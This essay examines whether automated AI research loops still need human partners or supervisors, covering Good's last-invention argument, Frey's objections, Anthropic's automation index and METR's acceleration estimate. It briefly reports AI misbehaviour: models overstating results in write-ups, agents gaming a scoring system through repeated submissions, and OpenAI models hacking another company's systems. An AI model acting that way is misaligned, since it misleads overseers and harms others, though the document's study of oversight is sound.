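# Whether an automated AI research loop still needs people: know-how, supervision and responsibility in the last-invention scenario

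## The last-invention argument and what it assumes about people

The last-invention scenario is the idea that the first machine better than people at designing machines would make further human invention unnecessary, because it would design a better machine, which would design a better one still, and so on. The British statistician I. J. Good published the idea in 1965, and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have quoted it ever since.

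Good used the term "intelligence explosion" for the rapid, self-reinforcing rise in capability that would follow. It would happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Recursive self-improvement is full if no person has to take part. In March 2026 the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey objected to the scenario in an Arab News column, *Will artificial general intelligence really be the ‘last invention’?* He argued that Good would be right only if people dropped out altogether. They could not remain even as partners, who do part of the work and so make the result better or faster, or as supervisors, who set the goal, check the work and can correct or stop it without doing it themselves. The dispute matters in practice because, if AI research cannot go on without people, its speed depends partly on theirs and they are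 in a position to stop it.

### Good's argument

Good (1965) begins *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defines this as a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, leading to an intelligence explosion that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

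Good defines the machine as better than every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he needs no separate evidence about what designers do. He argues less for the step from being able to design better machines to an intelligence explosion. That step requires somebody or something to build each design, and each generation must find improvements at least about as readily as the one before.

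In an earlier chapter, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good describes how the process might start. He supposes that the hard part is to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times more, and one that matched a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would then advance far faster than ever before, and human scientists "might have to take a back seat". In the 1965 paper, Good goes further and has ultraintelligent machines design all later machines, on principles he declines to guess.

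People still have a role in Good's 1962 chapter. Low-grade robots take their orders from people, and Good thought there should eventually be a single great machine under United Nations control. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978, though he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling and that he might be wrong. An editor's note at the end of the chapter raises a doubt similar to Frey's later one. The editor suggested that human scientists might keep an advantage in some very hard fields (he had psychical research in mind) because they get clues from experiences that are "not translatable into machine language".

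James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, complains that people who quote Good's paragraph almost always leave out the condition about docility. Frey's column leaves it out too. Good himself omitted it from a forecast reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, where he calls it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine will arrive within the twentieth century and be the last invention people need to make.

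With the condition restored, Good's claim about people is narrower than is usually thought. People no longer need to invent, but somebody still has to keep the machine under control, even if the machine has to explain how. Good therefore removes people as partners but keeps at least a limited role for them as supervisors. When Frey writes that people would have to become unnecessary "even as partners or supervisors", he is attacking a stronger thesis than the one in Good's full sentence, though it matches the version most people repeat fairly well.

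### The research loop

For a present-day AI system, the machine design Good wrote about is a cycle of research involving several kinds of work. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists six areas covering the tasks that researchers described in interviews: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing the results, communicating, and studying other people's work. These areas form a loop when they are arranged in the order the work is done, with the decision about the next model added at the end.

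Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model learns more from the same text if the easy passages come before the hard ones. The first piece of work is choosing this question from the hundreds that a laboratory has the resources to study. The second is designing an experiment with two small models, identical except for the order of their training text, and deciding in advance which test will compare them and how large a difference will count. Somebody then writes the code to reorder the text and makes sure that nothing else has changed by accident. Finally, computer chips train the models for hours or weeks by adjusting their weights, the numbers that store what they have learned.

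When the training ends, the result must be judged. The reordered model may have scored higher because of luck, a bug, or an effect that holds in small models but disappears in large ones. Somebody then decides whether the change goes into the next full-sized model, where it competes with other changes and a bad choice can spoil a very expensive training run. The loop closes when that finished model helps with the next round of research.

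An automated research loop is one in which AI systems choose, run and judge the research that produces their successors. The stages of this loop need not all be automated at once. The researchers Epoch AI interviewed disagreed considerably about the pace and extent of automation, but their predictions of what AI would take over all concentrated on software engineering, which is in the middle of the loop. They also separated the high-level planning of research directions from the detailed planning of experiments. This division places research judgement (the ability to choose which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach) mostly at the start and end of the loop. Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ divides the work of a leading AI company more finely, into more than sixty tasks, and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

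Model training is a part of the loop that does not fit easily within Good's definition, because it requires chips and electricity as well as thought, and intelligence alone cannot supply chips that have not been manufactured.

### Frey's reply

Frey grants, for the sake of argument, that future systems may learn, experiment and find new solutions far beyond the reach of today's models.

1. Invention is a chain that leads from an idea to something that works in the world, and its weakest link decides whether it succeeds. When AI automates the early links, people move to the ones that remain.
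2. AI is therefore the last invention only if people become unnecessary at every link, including as partners or supervisors. To reach that point AI has to outperform people who use AI, which is harder than outperforming people.
3. People become unnecessary in this way only if practical know-how can pass in full through digital channels.
4. They become unnecessary in this way only if machines can take over responsibility along with cognition.
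5. Neither of these conditions holds today.

Conclusion: in the world as it is, AI is not humanity's last invention, and people are becoming its decisive bottlenecks.

Frey illustrates the weakest-link idea with the space shuttle Challenger, which had excellent engines and software but broke apart 73 seconds after launch in 1986 because a small rubber seal failed in the cold. In medicine today, AI may greatly speed up the early search for a drug, but the drug helps nobody until it has passed clinical trials, a regulator has approved it and a factory can make it in quantity. Economists have built the weakest-link idea into growth models that can be used to estimate how much one slow step holds back the rest.

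The comparison with people who use AI rests on Frey's view that intelligence is not a single quantity that a machine simply has more of. A machine may be very fast and very good at finding patterns and still fail on rare cases, as strong Go programs did when an amateur player steered them into unfamiliar positions. Where the weaknesses of person and machine do not overlap, the two together should do better than either alone. Good's definition allows for this, because it compares the machine with any person, however clever, but not with a person working with the machine. A machine could outdo everyone at every task and still make an occasional mistake that a less capable person would catch.

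In the column, Frey illustrates know-how with examples from industry. Delegations from several countries visited Henry Ford's factories because no blueprint contained what they needed, and Toyota's methods were hard to copy for a similar reason. Frey adds that if knowledge spread without difficulty, firms would not crowd into Silicon Valley or the City of London. Philosophers call such know-how tacit knowledge, which its holder can use but cannot fully put into words. Codification would turn it into text, code or data that people can store and send.

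Frey anticipates the proposal to put cameras, microphones and sensors everywhere and codify whatever know-how is missing. He replies that workers might not share what they know, that recording everything would conflict with the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, and that the EU's AI Act does not automatically permit surveillance on that scale. He adds that even if legislators changed these laws, some know-how, especially judgement, might still resist digitising.

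Responsibility gets much less attention. The word appears once, in the second-to-last paragraph of the Arab News column, with no example or argument. It could mean that someone must be legally liable when an invention does harm, that someone must deserve the blame, or only that an official has to sign. A machine might meet one of these requirements but not the others, so the premise about responsibility needs more explanation than the rest.

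The argument is logically valid. The last-invention thesis requires both conditions, so it fails if either one does. Frey could therefore be wrong about know-how and still refute the thesis if he is right about responsibility. However, his conclusion is limited in two ways. First, the premise that neither condition holds is about the present, while Good was writing about a machine that did not exist yet, so a conclusion about the future also requires assuming that the conditions will continue to fail. Second, Frey writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he describes as a model able to perform any cognitive task, while Good's machine far surpasses every person at all such tasks. Someone could accept everything in the column about AGI and still think that Good's machine would overcome the obstacles.

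### Four senses of "necessary"

Both sides of this dispute rely on a claim about whether people are necessary, and "necessary" can mean at least four things.

- The work cannot be done without people. Take them away and it stops.
- The work goes better with people. Take them away and it continues, but more slowly or with more mistakes.
- Law or custom demands people. Take them away and the work may go just as well, but somebody has broken a rule.
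- Leaving people out would be unsafe or wrong, whatever the rules happen to be and however good the work looks.

Frey's premises draw on all four. Know-how that no machine can acquire would make people necessary for the work to happen. The claim that a person and a machine together outperform the machine alone is about doing the work better. Regulatory approval is a legal requirement. Responsibility may be a legal or a moral requirement, depending on which meaning Frey intends.

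A person can be unnecessary for the quality of AI research and still be needed for its safety. Suppose an AI system in a laboratory reads the results of each experiment and decides which changes go into the next model. Over several hundred decisions, it has been right more often than the best researcher on the staff, and adding the researcher's opinion has not improved its record. The work no longer needs the researcher. The company's rules may still require a researcher's signature, but the company could easily change them. Yet the system is also choosing what its own successor will be like. If training has left it with an aim that nobody intended, a long record of good technical decisions might not reveal that aim. A person with the power to refuse the system's changes would not share this fault, and so may be indispensable as a safety check.

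The four senses in which the loop may need people also differ in whether removing people would stop it. Their absence stops the loop by itself only if the work is impossible without them. In the other cases a laboratory can remove them and accept lower quality, a breach of the law or greater danger, and a laboratory in a race may decide that this is worthwhile. Good later came to a similar view. In a 1998 biographical note about himself, which Barrat found, he suspected that "survival" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, so he no longer expected anyone to meet the condition about control that he had attached to the last invention.

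Evidence about one sense is of little use for judging the others. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that most existing data come from capability benchmarks, standard tests of what an AI system can do, and that these may not reflect how far automation has gone in practice or its wider consequences. One consequence they want measured is whether automating AI research speeds up capabilities more than safety work. A benchmark can show that an AI system writes training code without help, but a higher score does not settle whether anyone should let it do so unsupervised.

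### The loop in the lab and invention in the world

"Last invention" also conflates two claims about what machines would do without people. The first is that a research loop inside a laboratory could continue, with each model building the next, until it reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at practically every intellectual task. The second is that inventions in general (drugs, engines, ways of organising a factory) could get from idea to everyday use with no human help. Good moves from the first claim to the second within his paragraph, since the explosion he describes concerns machines that design machines, but his conclusion covers everything people might ever need to invent. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind makes the same move in a slogan quoted by Frey, with "solving intelligence" as the first task and using it to "solve everything else" as the next.

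Either claim could be true without the other. A loop might produce a superintelligence in a data centre while the drugs it proposes wait years for trial results. Or the loop might stall well short of superintelligence, but the systems it had already produced might still learn to handle trials, supply chains and paperwork without people. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote talk from a machine-learning conference, makes a similar distinction. It defends treating AI as a normal technology when thinking about its effects on the world, unless and until there is a break such as recursive self-improvement. Evidence about how slowly earlier technologies spread therefore does not settle what happens inside the loop.

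Most of Frey's examples concern the world outside the AI research loop. Clinical trials affect whether a drug reaches patients, and training a language model involves no patients. Regulatory approval is also outside the loop, at least where the law governs the sale of a product and not the research. A law requiring human approval before a large training run would apply to the loop itself, but the column does not discuss one. The privacy rules that Frey cites would mostly make it harder to collect know-how from other people's workplaces. They would matter less to a laboratory learning from its own staff's code and experiment records, though European law protects employees too.

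The Ford and Toyota examples are about making goods, so they bear directly on invention in the world, but they also bear on the laboratory in two ways. First, the loop runs on chips, which are made in factories full of the know-how that Frey describes, so his argument would apply to a loop that needed many more chips. Second, the examples work as an analogy. If AI researchers have skills that never reach their papers or code, such as a feel for when a training run is going wrong, then the premise about know-how applies directly to the loop.

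The idea of a chain with weak links also applies to AI research, since a bug that nobody notices can ruin an expensive training run, much as a seal destroyed a shuttle. The Go example, the only one in the column that comes from AI, applies too, because a system with a hidden blind spot might misjudge its own experiments. In the World Economic Forum interview *An Oxford professor on AI’s potential for humanity*, Frey discusses AI research more directly than he does in the column. He expects the era of progress through more data and computing power to end gradually, and says that AI will then need new ideas and a new way of doing research. That makes choosing the question a more important step in the loop, but leaves open whether a person has to choose it.

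## What people still do in AI research at the leading labs

AI does not take over every part of research at once, so finding out whether people are still needed requires looking at the work task by task. Epoch AI drew up its list of more than sixty tasks for this purpose in June 2026. It modelled the list on O*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 jobs in the American economy by their tasks and skills. O*NET itself is too coarse to use here. The first task it lists for computer research scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which covers almost everything they do.

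Epoch AI divided the stages of the research cycle into smaller tasks. The "Run" stage, for instance, consists of watching training runs and catching problems as they emerge, keeping large clusters of chips healthy, and keeping the service that customers use stable. The group split a task further if AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times. It also made finer divisions among tasks that call for taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them.

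### The automation levels

Each of Epoch AI's ratings, or automation levels, stands for a different division of the work.

| Level | What AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | All the work |
| 1 | Occasional help, such as looking something up | The work, much as before |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drives the work and reviews everything |
| 3 | Large parts, under close direction | Makes the decisions and joins the parts together (a partner) |
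| 4 | Most of the task, from a general request | Corrects the course and approves the result (a supervisor) |
| 5 | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Frey's argument is about the top half of this table. People would be unnecessary as both partners and supervisors only if every task essential to the loop were at level 5.

The researcher in the previous section wanted to put the easy passages of a training text before the hard ones. At level 3, the researcher explains how to sort the passages, asks the AI for each piece of code, chooses between alternatives and assembles the program. At level 4, the researcher asks for a program that puts easy passages first, reads it and accepts it or asks for changes. At level 5, the AI generates the hypothesis that the order of the text matters, writes the program, tests it and puts it to use, and the researcher may never hear about it.

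The levels describe what people do, which is not quite the same as what the work requires. A Level 4 rating shows that a supervisor is present, but not that the supervisor improves anything. Epoch AI also calls its ratings quite subjective and invites others to find better methods.

### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied the scale to its own research in September 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) and how the company divides its computing power. In August, Claude was at level 4 for 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or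 above, and nothing that Anthropic measured was at level 5.

The difference between the two figures puts roughly two-thirds of the work at level 3. In August, therefore, people at Anthropic worked as partners with AI on most of the research and supervised AI on about a quarter of it. They did less than a tenth the older way, with AI helping on parts of a task at most.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

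The obvious weakness is that Claude did much of the rating. Using a second copy as the judge protects against careless errors, but two models with similar training may make the same mistake about what counts as leading a task. The records could also bias the result. Agents log everything they do, while a researcher who talks a colleague out of a bad experiment over lunch leaves no record. If the most valuable human contributions are of that kind, the index misses them and overstates the AI share.

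The rise since February is better evidence than the 26% itself, because a constant bias would affect both dates. But a slightly more reliable model could have produced a large rise if many tasks were just short of the level 4 cut-off in the spring. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its internal systems and have them monitor figures like these, which should help with the problem of Claude judging Claude.

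### METR's estimate of the speed-up

An AI system could do most of the work in a laboratory without making the next model arrive much sooner. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about the pace of progress. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, accepts no payment from the companies for this work, though they give it access to their models.

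METR's staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to METR's summary, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the material Anthropic let them see included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently models train, computing budgets, staff numbers, internal surveys and documents about research that AI had done autonomously. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic held back a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive.

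METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main evidence it could publish is an index that Anthropic calculates from benchmark scores. Since October 2025 this index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

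METR was confident that the change did not come from faster growth in the computing power used to train models. It attributed about 80% of the present acceleration to the use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would now be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without that contribution. Anthropic's engineers were already using Claude to write code in 2025, so the old pace included some help from AI, and the doubling understates the difference between research with AI and research without it.

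Anthropic's staff told METR that the gain came mainly from AI assisting people, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. Frey is therefore right that people remain in the loop as partners and supervisors, but the pace still seems to have doubled. The absence of level 5 is limited reassurance, because a research loop can speed up a great deal while people are still in it.

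The estimate could be too high because the index mostly covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, and because Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. It could also be too low, because some growth rates have risen again recently and the index has sometimes lagged behind the models' real-world effects.

Outsiders can do little to settle this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that material had been removed and whether its conclusions depended on that material, which they did. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's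 work harder to check, but defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

METR judged that Anthropic's public risk report of August understated how much the company's AI development was accelerating, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. One might have suspected a company about to sell shares of exaggerating its pace instead. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

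### Why code counts and self-reports run higher

Some of Anthropic's other figures are larger than a doubling. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as with no AI. By October, users of the best internal model estimated their own gain at around 12 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

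The eightfold figure counts lines of code, which measure quantity, and Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. One reason is that people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but no engineer would have spent four years on them, so the company did not save four years of work. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guessed in an October 2025 post that engineers' productivity would less than double even if AI wrote 90% of the code, for the similar reason that AI lets people produce a lot of low-value code with little effort.

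Writing code is only part of an engineer's job. Suppose it takes up half of the day and AI makes that half eight times faster. The same day's work then takes 56% of the time, so the engineer is about 1.8 times as fast overall. But Thomas Kwa argues in a July 2026 piece in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold increase implies that coding agents alone make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive.

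Self-reports are also unreliable because people are poor judges of their own speed. The clearest evidence comes from a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, whose abstract is reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Afterwards they believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with it. Those tools are long out of date and the slowdown is little guide to the effect of today's agents, but the gap between perceived and actual speed is a good reason to distrust a poll.

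In May, METR (2026) had made related criticisms of a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, citing its small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions. It considered the October polls, which were informal Slack votes, very weak evidence. People answered them with little effort, and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company.

Even if every answer were accurate, a researcher who finishes the code in an hour instead of a day would still have to wait for chips to train the models, and may be competing with colleagues for them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* includes a guess that the laboratory's staff would have to work about five times as fast for overall AI progress to double. It reports that another group's forecasting model puts the figure at about eight. Anthropic had thought doubling would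 take roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing. If Redwood's guess is right, METR's doubling would fit a real gain of about five in staff speed, less than half of what staff claimed in October. The gap between the staff's 12 and METR's 2 would then be partly exaggeration and partly a result of AI progress speeding up less than the researchers' own work.

### OpenAI and the other laboratories

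Most of the detailed evidence comes from one company. OpenAI has described its progress mainly in job titles, with targets of September 2026 for an AI "research intern" and March 2028 for an automated researcher. In early September 2026, it published an update on automating research. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI disclosed in the same post that it had paused some training after discovering that its models had hacked into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI has since said that it is making strong progress towards the 2028 target.

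Interns usually work on a question that somebody else has chosen, and somebody else checks their results. An AI research intern would therefore be at level 3 or 4 on Epoch AI's scale, however fast it worked. An automated researcher able to make progress on deep learning by itself would be closer to level 5. But two companies could use the same job title for systems with very different amounts of supervision.

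In October 2026, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues published *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a review of the industry for RAND, an American policy research institute. They reported that AI writes most of the new code at several leading laboratories, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. They also found no systematic reporting on how much of the research AI does, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's ideas.

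The finding covers only disclosed systems, and the laboratories keep their strongest systems private for months. METR's assessment fills part of this gap, because METR saw internal data on unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training as recently as the autumn. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. No outside group has published a comparable assessment of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so either could have a more autonomous system, though no public evidence points to one.

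### Who does each step now

For Anthropic, at least, these sources are detailed enough to go through the loop in order.

People still choose the research questions. Claude can work out a method when given a goal, but Anthropic reports large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue. One employee said that people have the ideas and the models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before.

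People and AI share the design of experiments. In one safety project, AI agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

AI writes most of the code. Engineers direct and review the work, and an automated reviewer also checks each change before it is merged.

AI now does much of the work of keeping experiments running. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a little text about the incident. Claude tested one setting after another until it found the obscure debugging option causing the crashes, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, when the company would have expected two or three days. The engineer only had to notice the problem and hand it over, so this is a good example of level 4.

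Judging the results is still mainly a human job, though that is less secure than it was a year ago. Anthropic counts this part of research judgement among the remaining human advantages. It also deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher had chosen badly, and it asked Claude models what they would do next. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. The improvement is more meaningful than the win rate, because Anthropic selected for researchers' mistakes and another Claude did the judging.

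The last step is deciding what goes into the next full-sized model. Anthropic's definition of level 5 includes deploying a solution without human involvement, and none of the work the company measured had reached that level. People therefore still seem to approve important changes, even if they no longer write them.

### Whether the remaining work is the hardest

Claude went from leading less than 1% of Anthropic's research to leading 26% in six months. The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated from this growth, in a calculation quoted by thezvi, and found that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The extrapolation works only if the later tasks are about as easy to automate as the earlier ones, and there is reason to doubt this because labs naturally hand over first the tasks that AI does well. A percentage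 of the work also gives no extra weight to rare decisions on which everything else depends, such as abandoning a line of research that has used half the computing budget.

Anthropic offers two replies to this objection. The first is that insights as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. Most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. The second is that research judgement may be one more skill that AI lacks for a while and then acquires. Anthropic adds that progress would keep accelerating even if Claude never acquired that judgement, because each researcher would be steering far more work.

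The first reply is a good argument that AI can speed up research a great deal, but people are still necessary if somebody has to supply a new idea every few years. If the second reply is right, research would not need people at all. But it is a prediction, and Anthropic itself concedes that more data and computing power may not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one.

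The task list can also change. Epoch AI points out that AI systems may not need to do some human tasks, such as writing a memo that summarises the main findings, if they can share what they know in other ways. New tasks may appear, and future systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research. A laboratory could therefore close the loop while several listed tasks are still at level 0, or reach level 5 on every one and still depend on a person for a task that isn't on the list.

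All of these figures also come from laboratories where people still choose the questions and step in when something goes wrong, so it is hard to tell how much of the success depends on these people. Testing this directly would mean removing them and measuring how far the AI gets alone.

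## Tests of AI agents that do research without people

In 2026, several groups gave AI agents a research problem, computing power and a few days, then compared the results with the work of human researchers. The agents handled the engineering well, so research judgement mostly determined whether they succeeded. Whether the research loop needs people permanently or only for now depends on whether models can learn that judgement.

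### Open-ended questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) set one of the hardest tests. It took the central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so an agent could not find the answer online or have learned it in training. Each paper's authors wrote out the question without hinting at a promising approach, and later graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

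One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to build a detector for when a model designed for tables of data starts receiving data unlike what it had before. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and additional credit for renting chips.

The authors rejected both papers, giving the persona paper a 2 and the detector paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and only one software fault needed a human programmer. Their first ideas were also good, and both reviewers said that these resembled their own early approaches. The problems arose in what the agents did after that.

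The persona agent had set aside about 42 hours for exploring different methods but settled on one after five. The detector agent considered six approaches and dropped all of them within 14 hours, based on small tests, with more than 100 hours left. It then argued that no such detector could exist, which Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called "a huge leap". The AI reviewers that the agents could consult pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again, and both stopped with more than half of their model credit unspent. Both showed poor research judgement in giving up on individual ideas too early and on the whole project too late.

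Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex software, to check whether the first model or its software had caused the failure. This agent made the opposite mistake with its budget. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly. Unlike the earlier agent, which had relied almost entirely on artificial examples, it found real data to work with, but it still produced nothing new.

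The sample was tiny, with only two questions, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. They had also spent months answering the same questions themselves and might have preferred their own approach. The agents had to submit a paper, so they could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. These biases could have shifted a borderline grade, but the papers scored 1 and 2 out of 6, far from the borderline.

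*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that did not need a grader's opinion. Models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models overstated these results in their write-ups, which matters for a research loop because the next round of work would build on those write-ups.

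Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the human method. Because of that knowledge, their scores are poor evidence of whether they could invent such a method, but they do suggest that knowing of an idea is not enough to make it work. Kirgis and colleagues point out that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. If Epoch AI tested the limited version, Fable 5's 2% result may understate what the underlying model could do.

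### Choosing between proposals

Other researchers test judgement alone, by asking models to assess ideas without carrying them out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used 135 proposals for AI safety research written by Claude. Ten safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. A model then had to predict which of two proposals a researcher had preferred.

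The final test contains 92 fairly clear pairs, in which the researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with these preferences about 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so Fable 5 only just beat chance and no other model clearly did.

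Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance at judging proposals, although Baig and colleagues count both among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. The test had too few pairs to rank the models reliably.

Some of the models' mistakes look correctable. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question they were written for, despite instructions not to. When the researchers hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on pairs written for the same question. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer.

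The human figure is also less impressive than it appears, because the human advantage in this test comes from the clear cases. Before the discussions, and with every level of confidence included, researchers' preferences matched those of their colleagues only 53% of the time. Most of the proposals may have been about equally good, or experienced researchers may not be very good at telling them apart. Either way, a person who chooses between two ordinary proposals may add little.

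On a much larger scale, *IdeaTaste* (2026) measured how closely more than 90,000 proposals from AI agents, in four areas of AI research, matched the papers that human researchers went on to write. The agents fell well short. They were better at finding the directions that a research community was working on than at turning a direction into the concrete approaches that people later pursued. Kirgis and colleagues saw a similar pattern of good opening ideas followed by poor decisions. However, the measure in *IdeaTaste* doesn't test whether an idea is right, and an agent would lose marks for an excellent idea that nobody else had thought of.

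### Problems with a fixed score

Agents do far better when somebody has already decided what counts as success. The clearest case is the Anthropic safety project in which agents designed every experiment themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. The problem resembles a future in which people have to supervise AI smarter than themselves.

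In the experiment, a small model judged which of two chatbot answers was better, and a larger model learned from these error-prone judgements. The score was the share of the performance gap that a training method recovered:

recovered share = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

The test started with a gap between the teacher's accuracy and the accuracy the student could reach by learning from correct labels, and measured how much of it each method recovered. If those accuracies are 60% and 80%, a method that brings the student to 70% recovers half the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings on a forum, and recovered 97%. The agents worked a total of 800 hours and cost about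 $18,000.

The comparison favors the agents in some ways. The two researchers were adjusting known methods, while the agents were free to devise new ones and had far more working hours. The agents could also submit answers to the scoring system as often as they liked, and they exploited this in ways none of the researchers had predicted. Some tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. Others changed one answer at a time and watched the score to work out which answer was correct.

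The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems that they had not used while developing it. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on a production-scale Claude model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they did not adapt the method well enough. In a research loop, somebody would have to adapt the method and decide whether the failure meant it was no good.

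People had chosen the problem and how to score it, and they also helped by giving each agent a different, loosely described direction to start from. With these directions, the agents made faster progress and finished with a higher score. Without them, the agents converged on a few approaches. But agents given detailed instructions, which set a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing, did worse than agents that organised their own work.

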